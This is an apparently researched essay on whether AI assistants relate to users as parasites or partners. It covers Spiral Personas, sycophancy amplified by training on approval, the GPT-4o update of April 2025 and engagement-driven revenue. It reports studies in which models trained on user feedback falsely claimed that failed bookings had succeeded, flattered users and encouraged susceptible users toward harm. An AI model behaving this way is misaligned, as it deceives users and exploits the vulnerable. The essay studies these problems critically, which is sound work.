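The user talks to the model, so the model may seem the more natural partner. Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025), in *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, start from a plausible story about how the model could become a harmful partner. A person can find something out directly, which takes effort, or ask a machine, which is easy but less reliable. The more often the person asks the machine, the harder it becomes to manage without it. Meanwhile, the machine learns about the person and, through the person, about the world. Hu-Bolz and Stovold call this outcome characteristic of parasitism because the machine gains information and the person loses a skill.

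They then simulate a game with three players: a user, a machine and the user's environment. Each player is in one of two states. The user has either good knowledge of a task ($s=1$) or little ($s=0$), the machine has a stronger or weaker model ($m=1$ or $0$), and the environment is more or less complex ($e=1$ or $0$). In each round, the user sends a prompt, $r$, and receives a reply, $o$. By trial and error, the simulated user learns which prompts bring the best rewards. In the simplest version of the game, the chance that the user will have good knowledge in the next round is:

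$$P(s_{\text{next}}=1)=\sigma\big(\omega_m\,m\,o+\omega_a\,r\,o+\gamma_s\,s\,o+\omega_s\,s+\omega_e\,e+\omega_0\big)$$

The letters on the right stand for values in the current round, and the function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The researchers choose the $\omega$ weights, and $\omega_m$ sets how strongly the machine affects the user. The weight $\gamma_s$ lets a reply have a different effect on someone who already knows a lot. In the full game, similar equations govern the machine and the environment.

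To see who influences whom, Hu-Bolz and Stovold measure transfer entropy. In its simplest form, the transfer entropy from machine to user is:

$$T_{M\to S}=I(S^{t+1};\,M^t\mid S^t)$$

The transfer entropy from the machine ($M$) to the user ($S$) is the amount of information that the machine's present state adds to a prediction of the user's next state when the user's present state is already known. If the user's next state is a fair coin toss whatever the machine does, the transfer entropy is zero. If the machine's state is a fair coin toss each round and the user always copies it one round later, the transfer entropy is one bit. Swapping $M$ and $S$ gives the transfer entropy from the user to the machine.

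In the run that Hu-Bolz and Stovold label "machine parasite", information flows mainly from the user to the machine, and the user strongly influences the machine but learns almost nothing from it. The two states vary together at first and then diverge, which they interpret as the machine attending to the user just long enough to learn to predict them. They describe the lopsided flow as parasitic.

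But they had built much of that lopsidedness into the run by setting $\omega_m$ to 0.1, so that the machine would barely influence the user. Through this weight, replacing a weak model with a strong one can change the user's chance of having good knowledge by at most 2.5 percentage points. In some other runs the weight is 6, which is enough to raise an even chance to over 99%. The run therefore illustrates what one-way influence looks like in these measurements, but it gives no reason to expect such influence from ChatGPT. It also fits poorly with the original story, in which the person relies on the machine more and more, because here the machine hardly affects the user.

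The measures of gain are also odd. Hu-Bolz and Stovold treat the user's high entropy as a sign that the user retains a lot of information, and the machine's falling entropy as something it achieves using information extracted from the user. Entropy measures how unpredictable a state is. With two possible states, it is highest when both are equally likely and zero when one is certain. A user who always had good knowledge would therefore have zero entropy. So would a machine stuck permanently in its weaker state, and it is hard to see that as a benefit to the machine.

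Even in real data, a one-way flow of information would not show harm. A person who dictates letters to a transcription program gives it a lot of information and learns nothing from it, but saves hours of typing. In the opposite case, a flattering assistant strongly influences a user and harms them by talking them into a bad investment. Unlike sugar, information stays with the giver after it is shared, so whether sharing it harms the giver depends on what the recipient does with it.

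*Mutual Prediction in Human-AI Coevolution* (Loewith, 2025) suggests that how well two parties predict each other shapes the kind of relationship they form, who has power in it and how stable it is. Humans have generally predicted the animals they domesticated better than those animals predicted them. That gave farmers and dog owners control, but sheep and pet dogs can fare very differently under it. Similarly, a provider that can predict its users has more opportunity to exploit them, but this ability alone doesn't show whether it does.

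Hu-Bolz and Stovold acknowledge that the main drawback of their work is that it isn't calibrated to real-world data, and they plan user studies to estimate how people's knowledge changes from one prompt to the next. Such studies could show how strongly assistants influence users. Detecting parasitism would also require comparing how people fare with and without the assistant.

A model might also gain from its users by staying in service. In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, which many ChatGPT users had become attached to, and brought it back within days after they protested. In its announcement *Retiring GPT-4o*, OpenAI (2026) explained that some paying users had needed more time to move to other models, and set 13 February 2026 as the date for removing it from ChatGPT. The users' attachment had kept the model in the product for another six months. This is somewhat like a host keeping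 its partner alive, but OpenAI decided both to restore the model and to remove it, so a model's survival depends on its users only as far as the provider allows.

### Personas that recruit

According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a language model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and later training draws out and refines one of them, the assistant. A long conversation can bring out a different one. The partner could therefore be a persona, which could in principle move from one company's model to another's.

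*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes personas that seemed to do this. Lopez wanted to know what chatbots were doing with users who had become psychotic, so she searched by hand through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts and a few other websites. Psychosis was uncommon among the cases she found. More often, users reported that they had "awakened" a persona, usually in GPT-4o, and then began to promote it. Lopez named these Spiral Personas because they kept returning to the image of a spiral.

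In a typical case, the awakening came in April 2025. By May the user was posting long statements on the persona's behalf, and by June the pair had started a project. Some pairs wrote "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chat. Others made "spores", files describing a particular persona in enough detail to restore it later or on another model. Other projects included forums, campaigns for AI rights and manifestos, many of them explicitly intended for the training data of future models. By July, some accounts posted almost nothing that a human had written. When Lopez tried a few of the seeds on ChatGPT 5, about half produced the intended kind of persona.

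Lopez judged many cases to be benign but most to be parasitic, mainly because the personas reinforced false beliefs, including the user's inflated sense of importance. The effects ranged from preventing suicide to causing it. She told a critic that she had tried to write that most cases were harmless but couldn't honestly do so. She gave few details of what people believed, partly to protect them from hostile attention, so her judgement is hard to check. A false belief is harmful, but classing a case as parasitism requires some idea of how the person would have fared without the persona, and public posts rarely provide one.

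Lopez could find only people who posted, so she missed anyone who had a similar conversation and kept it private. She also had only a few transcripts showing how the conversations began. She names heavy cannabis or psychedelic use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism among the strongest predictors, but she had no comparison group, so these may partly describe who joins such forums. She describes the projects as a very consistent development, but the nonprofit CivAI, which tracked similar personas, found that only about 30% went on to organise one, according to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026). Lopez has estimated that there were about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025, though this number is uncertain.

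One commenter objected that the word "parasite" leaves out the users' reasons. Someone who believes that a conscious being is trapped in a chatbot will naturally try to help it, which the commenter called misguided altruism. Lopez answered that a host's good motives don't make a parasite harmless. Lopez is right about the definition, but the commenter's point matters for explaining why the text spreads. If people pass it on only because they believe it, correcting the belief should stop them.

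### The text as the parasite

Lopez considers the persona the agent and the model the material it lives in. Douglas (2026), in *Persona Parasitology*, argues that the persona is only a symptom of a pattern of information, which is what reproduces and can exist in both models and people. The pattern is more like a virus than a bacterium because it cannot act on its own. If so, a persona could be entirely sincere in its kindness while the pattern behind it harms the user as it spreads. Asking the persona about its intentions, or even verifying them, would not settle whether the relationship was harmful.

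Douglas applies the theory that microbes lose less by harming their hosts when they spread easily between unrelated hosts. He expects personas that get people to post widely to be more harmful than those in lasting private relationships, since a private persona loses its only user if that user breaks down. But the theory does not always hold, as the bacterial virus M13 did not become harmful even when Shapiro and colleagues gave it new hosts every day.

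*Persona Parasitology* makes testable predictions. Douglas expected distinct strains to appear within about a year, some suited to Reddit and others to private relationships or different kinds of people. He would count it as evidence against strong selection if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026. He expected features that help the pattern spread, such as seeds and appeals for AI rights, to persist while spirals and other decorative features changed. If companies tried to suppress the personas, he expected subtler ones to appear within months. He was least sure of his last prediction, that cases would divide into quiet, nearly harmless ones and dramatic, very harmful ones, with fewer in between.

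The main development by August 2026 was a decline in posts, which had dropped sharply after GPT-4o's retirement in February, according to TechRepublic, although about half the accounts that Lopez first recorded were still active and devoted to the subject. Brinsa (2026), drawing on reporting by *The Verge*, writes in *A Religion With No Church* that many of the accounts attracted little or no response and some seemed intended for future training data. Neither source describes separate strains. The spiral was still the central image, which counts somewhat against the prediction that decoration would drift, although people who search for spirals will miss any descendants that have dropped them.

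The other two predictions remain largely untested. Changing the wording may get a persona past an output filter, but not past the retirement of its model. PC Gamer's *People with AI partners are looking for a new home* describes users preparing to move their companions to other companies' models, but this was users transferring personas by hand rather than personas evolving to escape detection. Nobody has measured how harm is distributed, and the quietest cases are the least likely to come to light. Douglas acknowledged that if the phenomenon stayed small, it might go through too few generations to form strains. Parasitology would then be of little use for predicting what happens next, which seems to be the case so far.

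It is also unclear how much the pattern spread. Lopez later produced similar behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data ended in August 2024, months before the first wave of cases. The model could not have learned the pattern from Spiral posts, so it must already have had the tendency. Many people may therefore have arrived at the same persona separately, though the seeds suggest some transmission as well. Douglas allows for both by comparing the pattern to prions, misfolded proteins that can arise spontaneously and then convert others.

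If most cases arose separately, it remains to be explained why GPT-4o produced so many. Lopez noticed that they multiplied at the start of April 2025, just after the model was updated on 27 March. A commenter on Douglas's essay proposes that mystical talk holds some people's attention extremely well, so a model trained to win approval or engagement could learn to steer towards it. No one has shown that this happened with GPT-4o. If it did, the personas would be a by-product of the provider's choices, and explaining them would not require the text itself to be a parasite.

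### What the user and the provider gain

For an engagement-optimised assistant, the provider is the best choice of partner, because it gains or loses according to how people use the assistant and decides which version they get. The provider selects among versions of the assistant as a farmer keeps seed from the plants that yield most. When the team behind the mental-health chatbot Ash kept whichever prompt brought the most users back, the prompt gained nothing from being kept. Where one company rents a model from another to build its app, both may profit, but the partner to study is the company that chooses between versions.

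The spreading pattern is still worth studying where no company benefits, for instance when people run a persona at home on a freely downloadable model. That relationship is different from the one between a user and a provider, so whether each partner benefits or is harmed has to be worked out separately. The man who sued the chatbot company could be in both relationships at once, one parasitic and the other harmful to everyone involved.

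The provider's gain is fairly easy to express in money. It is the fees and advertising income a user brings in, plus the value of their data for improving or selling products, minus the cost of serving them. The baseline is the provider's position if that person had never signed up. Engagement is only a proxy for this gain. A subscriber on a flat fee who starts sending twice as many messages costs more to serve and pays no more, so the extra use benefits the provider only if it makes the subscriber more likely to stay or has some other value. This accounting includes advertisers through their payments to the provider, and it treats anything a user regrets buying as a cost to the user.

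The benefits and harms to the user have no common unit. Ecologists can convert sugar, phosphorus and protection into fitness, but few people would judge an assistant by its effect on their reproductive success. An assistant might save someone an hour of paperwork, deprive them of an hour of sleep, comfort them after a funeral and leave them with a false belief about their health, and there is no agreed way to weigh these effects against one another. Researchers can measure such outcomes separately, using test scores, earnings, hours slept or symptoms of depression. If some improve while others get worse, whether the user benefits overall depends on how much weight each one gets.

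The user seems the right person to set those weights, since it is not a mistake to prefer an easier working day to a sharper memory for phone numbers. But the relationship with the assistant can also change the user's judgement. Lopez describes people who felt energised and hopeful because a chatbot had convinced them that they had a special part in a new era, and most of them would presumably have rated it highly. The users' own priorities should still be used, but the facts have to come from a source other than the assistant. A rating given in the middle of a conversation is a poor guide to both the priorities and the facts.

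## Training on user approval and the drift toward flattery

Providers use people's ratings of an assistant to decide what the next version will be like, because ratings are easy to collect, though they can be unreliable. If people approve of some responses that do them no good, training on approval will make those responses more common. Flattery is the obvious example, because most people enjoy hearing that they are right.

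### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

Sharma and colleagues (2023) found early evidence that training on user approval can lead to flattery. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), they examined Anthropic's data on human choices between responses and found that people were more likely to choose responses that matched the user's beliefs. Training a model to score well on such preferences sometimes made it agree with users at the expense of the truth.

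Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this should happen. They start with a model that has not yet learned from preferences and gives response $y$ to message $x$ with probability $\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$. Training then raises the reward $r$, with the usual penalty for drift. If the training works perfectly, the new probabilities are:

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

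Here $\beta$ sets how hard the training pushes for reward, and $Z_x(\beta)$ makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a user writes that antibiotics will cure their cold, which is false. The starting model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time. Raters who see both responses choose the agreeable one 55% of the time, perhaps because it sounds kinder. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 55% preference corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Each unit of $\beta$ therefore multiplies the odds of agreement by about 1.22:

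| Training pressure ($\beta$) | Odds of agreeing | Share of responses that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 30% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 34% |
| 5 | 1.17 | 54% |
| 10 | 3.19 | 76% |
| 20 | 23.7 | 96% |

The raters were almost indifferent, but at a pressure of 10 the model agrees with the false claim three times out of four. If they had chosen the correction 55% of the time instead, the same pressure would have cut agreement from 30% to about 5%. The starting model also matters, because one that initially agreed with the false claim 0.1% of the time would still do so less than 1% of the time at that pressure.

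A provider can also generate several responses and send the one with the highest score. The size of the score difference then has no effect. With four candidates, the user in the example gets a correction only if all four are corrections, so 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, of the responses sent agree with the user. A 51% preference among raters would have the same effect as a 55% one, provided the reward model learned it accurately.

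Raters can prefer the agreeable response in most comparisons and still produce a reward that favours corrections. Suppose that in nine of ten comparisons, 55% of raters choose the agreeable response over the correction, but in the tenth the correction is so clear that 95% choose it. On the log-odds scale that the formula uses, the nine small majorities add up to 1.8 in favour of the agreeable responses, while the one large majority adds 2.9 in favour of the corrections. Corrections therefore score higher on average.

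To test whether real reward models score sycophantic responses higher, Shapira and colleagues wrote messages in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each message they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that didn't, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The responses that agreed had the higher average score for roughly 30–40% of messages, which is a minority but still a large share. Picking the highest-scoring of several candidate responses made sycophancy more common on those messages and rarer on the rest.

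Who rates the responses may also matter. A paid rater who knows that antibiotics don't work on viruses can mark down an answer that says they do, but the user who asked probably believes that answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the same people write the messages and rate the responses. They did not test this, but users do both when they rate a response with a thumbs-up button.

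### How much comes from the ratings

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for a bias towards agreement in three large datasets of human preferences. HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used, comes from paid crowdworkers. Chatbot Arena comes from a public website where visitors vote on responses to their own questions. Community Alignment, designed to capture differences in values, comes from annotators from five countries. An AI grader judged how far each response sided with the user and whether the user's claim was valid.

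The table gives the share of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

| Collection | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

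Much of the preference for agreement is thus a preference for agreeing with people who are right. A model trained on it could still learn to agree with users in general. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where visitors who were wrong about moral and personal matters strongly favoured responses that took their side. This fits the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own questions, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

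Providers also use AI models as raters, which can introduce their own bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write scoring guidelines for 20 desirable-sounding values, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. The request did not mention agreement, but Claude wrote in the guideline for social harmony that the judge should reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model on each guideline and on its opposite. The copies trained on the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for the copies trained on the opposites. The differences were small, but they were in the same direction for all 20 pairs.

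Biased ratings may not be the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Models usually learn to imitate example conversations before they learn from preferences. On all three benchmarks, each model's sycophancy score at the end of this imitation stage was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In one model, OLMo 3, the largest rise in agreement with users' opinions came after preference training, during training on tasks with checkable answers.

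Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training text may be more responsible for the bias than users' preferences. But some of the example conversations came from larger commercial models that had learned from preferences, so those preferences could have introduced the bias indirectly. The three models have at most 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the study did not examine what happens when a provider retrains a released product on its users' reactions.

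If much of the sycophancy is there before preference training, correcting the reward has a limited effect. Shapira and colleagues propose penalising any response that endorses a false claim, with a penalty just large enough to stop preference training from adding sycophancy. In the antibiotics example, a penalty of 0.20 would leave the model agreeing 30% of the time, as it did before preference training.

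### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a strikingly sycophantic version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it less than a week later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, it described the training and testing in more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Besides flattering users, the new version had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

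OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

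A modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction one point above a flattering response, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering response two points higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 20%, the correction scores 0.4 points higher overall. If the weights change to 60% and 40%, the flattering response scores 0.2 points higher, and further training makes flattery more common. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its own.

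Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard tests of ability, behaviour and safety, had experts try the model, and gave it to a small number of users. The test results looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some of the experts said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users seemed to like it, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that OpenAI had just added to the training.

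The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when users like the new version, and to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Tracking long-term satisfaction should catch advice that people come to regret, but people who still believe the flattery may remain satisfied.

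OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account separates the effect of the thumbs data from the effects of the other changes. The episode is still the clearest public case of a retrained assistant becoming worse for its users while many of them approved. The change was also far easier to reverse than the evolution of less cooperative rhizobia, because OpenAI had kept the old model and could restore it. The update cannot explain the first wave of Spiral Personas, which began about three weeks earlier.

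Meta's developers had a similar problem with their AI characters. Nie and colleagues found that people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where "thank you" and other pleasantries are common, so a model that predicts thumbs-ups learns to favour flattery. Users also seldom reward a clarifying question, even when it leads to a better answer. The team used these predictions only to help rank candidate responses and did not train on them directly. According to Shapira and colleagues' analysis, ranking can also amplify a bias, although the team combined the predictions with other scores.

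Users approve of some harmful conversations more than others. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs ratings of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and found that conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The share was still above average when the user had actually adopted a distorted belief, but well below average when the user had acted on the assistant's influence or adopted its value judgements. People may notice a bad decision more easily than a false belief, in which case training on thumbs-downs would discourage only some kinds of harm.

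### Singling out susceptible users

Training on approval can harm some users more than others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small Llama model on feedback from users simulated by other language models. In each round, they trained it to produce more conversations like those with the best feedback and fewer like those with the worst. The model had already been through safety training, and at first it behaved well in almost every case.

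In one setting, users asked for help booking a trip, but the booking tool failed and the users couldn't see the error. Users gave bad feedback when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that it had made the booking or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, users wanted the model to encourage them to take drugs, steal or become violent, and rewarded it for doing so. The model learned to encourage them within a few rounds.

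Few real people would reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the second experiment with a mixture of users. Only some approved of harmful encouragement, and background notes described those users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up just 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. It also learned to do this when the notes did not call them gullible.

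Averages can hide this kind of exploitation. If 98 users each gain one unit of benefit and two users each lose 20, the average user still gains 0.58 units, and the relationship looks like a mutualism. Standard tests can hide it too. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the differences disappeared.

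Fixing the problem during training also proved difficult. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the total, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the experiment with the drug users and thieves. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but not reliably. In the booking experiment it stopped the lies, but the model began steering people away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

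Later work suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the setting. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) adapted three of the settings, made half the users susceptible and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. It measured exploitation as how much more harmfully each model treated susceptible users than others. When the model played a therapist and its instructions described the user's weaknesses, larger models exploited them less (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation). When it was a general assistant and had to infer the weakness from the user's writing, larger models exploited them more (+0.81 for personal advice and +0.72 for politics), perhaps because they are better at reading such clues.

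In the therapy setting, the larger models also earned high ratings with much less harmful advice, so pleasing a vulnerable person doesn't always require harming them. The training method may have helped, because Eshuijs and colleagues compared a few responses to the same message at a time, while Williams and colleagues picked the extremes from a large batch, which gives rare harmful responses more chance to spread. Both studies used simulated users and models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. They show that feedback from a susceptible minority can teach a model to treat that minority badly, but they don't measure how often this happens in real products.

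### What flattering advice does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the main evidence of effects on real people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first tested 11 models on requests for personal advice. On general questions, the models endorsed the user's actions or plans 48% more often than human advisers did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

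They then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves as the person whom forum readers had found at fault in a dispute, and read a response that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The flattering chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial assistants do.

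In the live conversations, people who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who talked to the critical one, a 25% increase. They were also about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote a letter to the other person, 75% of those who received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received flattery.

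Participants nevertheless rated the flattering responses 9–15% higher in quality, trusted their source more and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. Some called the source objective or fair, although it had only taken their side. Telling people that a response came from an AI rather than a human lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its influence on them.

The training mechanism depends on this gap between approval and benefit, but the gap doesn't show that flattering assistants leave people worse off than no assistant. The experiments compared flattery with criticism and didn't include a group that received no advice, so some of the difference may be a benefit of the criticism. In the live conversations, nobody established who was at fault, and some participants may have been justified in thinking they were right. The results also cover only intentions and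 one letter, not what people did afterwards. Part of any harm falls on the friend or partner who never gets an apology, who is neither the user nor the provider.

### When agreement helps

An assistant that agrees with its user is often correct. A tenant who rightly believes the landlord owes them a deposit gains nothing from an argument about it. Someone who prefers a quiet birthday has made no claim that needs checking. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore count agreement as a failure only when the user's claim calls for correction or qualification, and treat strong disagreement with a valid claim as a separate mistake. Even giving way under pressure can help if the user was right.

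Warmth is different from agreement. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, responses had either a warm, human tone or a neutral, machine-like one. The verdict in the response affected how right participants felt and how willing they were to make amends, but the tone did not affect either. An assistant can therefore be kind while telling someone that they behaved badly. However, a study by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite, found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

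The two are hard to separate in an ordinary product. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) told one version of GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, another to be mildly sycophantic and a third to be strongly sycophantic, and gave a fourth no such instruction. They repeatedly challenged each version on factual questions. The objective version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the uninstructed one 60% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%.

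About 400 people then each used one of the versions, either to discuss policy questions or to get feedback on emails. In the discussions, people rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, even though its instructions told it to be respectful. They liked the strongly sycophantic version no better than the uninstructed one, so adding flattery to an already agreeable assistant may gain a provider little. The added flattery also didn't make these conversations longer, although the study capped them at seven turns. Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people disliked the objective version's disagreement or its manner.

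The flattery also did no measurable damage to the emails, whose final quality was about the same with every version, perhaps because a complaint about a noisy neighbour is easy to write without much help. In a harder technical task, Bo and colleagues, cited by Naveed and Fain, found that sycophantic help could keep beginners from correcting their misconceptions. An assistant that praises everything probably does little harm when the user's work is already good, and much more when it contains a serious mistake.

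### How sycophantic current models are

Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages containing claims that were false, disputed or impossible to verify. Rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models, with some Claude models close to zero. The newest models tested, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, now have successors, but the range shows that a chatbot can be built without frequent flattery.

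A model that scores low on one test of sycophancy may not score low on another. Without special instructions, GPT-5.4-mini sided with the user's opinion 72–80% of the time in Naveed and Fain's tests, where 50% would be neutral. But when the user only asked whether it was sure, even the strongly sycophantic version changed to a wrong answer just 15% of the time. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites research showing that models give way at different rates depending on whether the user asserts something or asks about it. It also warns that many benchmarks use an AI judge that nobody has checked against human opinion. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked theirs, and it matched human judgements about 92% of the time.

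Information about the user can make an assistant more sycophantic. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect. The length of the added text alone does not explain the increase, because a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced agreement. The profiles described invented people, and a real product's memory may be less complete, so the effect in everyday use could be smaller.

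The models also agreed more with people who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, who were also the least likely to look for a second opinion. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time when the message signalled that the user was closed to disagreement, and 14% of the time when it signalled openness.

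## Revenue from attention and the point where more use stops helping

A provider that earned more when people talked more might favour versions of an assistant that keep them talking, even if it ignored users' ratings. Whether more use brings in more revenue depends on who pays and what they pay for.

### What each kind of income rewards

Advertising revenue depends most directly on use. OpenAI, which began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, bills advertisers for views or clicks, and they can also ask it to aim for conversions, meaning purchases or other results they want. Payment by view rewards long conversations because they leave room for more ads. The subject matters more when advertisers pay by click, so a two-minute conversation about which washing machine to buy may earn more than a three-hour one about a break-up. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026),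 most campaigns by August 2026 either paid by the click or used bidding aimed at outcomes. This makes revenue less dependent on time spent, but the outcomes are those the advertiser wants, and the buyer may regret the purchase.

Ads also change what a free user is worth. Every reply uses computing power, so without ads, a free user who sends more messages is mostly an expense unless they later subscribe. With ads, the extra messages can bring in enough revenue to cover their cost. In its ad test, OpenAI let free users opt out of ads in exchange for fewer messages a day.

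Flat subscriptions give a provider less reason to want heavy use, because heavy use raises its costs but not its fees. ChatGPT's $20 and $200 monthly plans also carry no ads, according to Fortune (2026). The most profitable subscriber would renew every month and hardly use the product, but people tend to cancel what they don't use. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) argues that subscriptions align the company's goals with its users', since people whom ChatGPT helps will stay subscribed. This holds to the extent that people can tell whether ChatGPT helps them. The participants who preferred flattering advice in Cheng and colleagues' experiments might well have renewed a subscription to get more of it.

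Developers and businesses often pay by the amount they use. OpenAI describes this spending as growing "in direct proportion to outcomes delivered", but a model that needs five attempts to fix a bug runs up a larger bill than one that fixes it on the first. These customers can at least see the bill and switch to a cheaper model, whereas users of a free chatbot get no similar record of the time they have lost.

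Investors' expectations add to the pressure. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), OpenAI told investors to expect $2.5 billion from ads in 2026 and $100 billion in 2030, when it hopes to have 2.75 billion weekly users. ChatGPT had just over 1.2 billion in October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI would therefore have to roughly double its users and raise its yearly ad income per weekly user from about $2 to about $36. More use of ChatGPT would make that easier, though OpenAI could also try to get there without it, by charging more for each ad or showing more ads in each conversation.

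### Why use is a poor guide to what people want

A provider can also push people to overuse a product while sincerely trying to please them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare online platforms to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may have been eating without thinking and hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

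Their model describes a user who looks at one item after another, such as posts or videos, and has two "selves". The far-sighted self knows what the user really wants. It gets an average value of $v$ from each item while it is interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability $q$. The impulsive self just wants the next item, and after any given item it takes over with probability $p$, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's moreishness. The far-sighted self can end the session only when the impulsive self lets it. If the time spent on one item would have been worth 1 elsewhere, the average session works out as follows:

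$$\text{items viewed}=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$\text{net value to the user}=\frac{v-1}{1-q}-\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first term in each equation covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers those they viewed only on impulse. Each impulsive item makes the session one item longer and the user one unit worse off. The far-sighted self also decides whether to open the app, and does not open it if the net value would be negative.

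For example, suppose that an item is worth 2 on average while the user is interested:

| Change to the content | $p$ | $q$ | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

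A platform that measures only session length can't tell the last two rows apart, although one user gains 10 and the other gains nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the version with the most engagement always leaves the user with a net value of zero. If the platform increases moreishness any further, the user quits abruptly. The platform's data would show use rising steadily until then, with no warning that the user was about to quit.

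Content that is more moreish may also be more enjoyable, so it is not always worse for the user. If the value of an item in the example rose from 2 to 2 + $p$, the user's net value would increase from 5 to about 6.5 as $p$ rose to 0.55, then fall to zero at about $p = 0.9$. Engagement would rise throughout. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore advise platforms to work out what kind of content they have, rather than to ignore engagement. Even a little data other than engagement can help with this.

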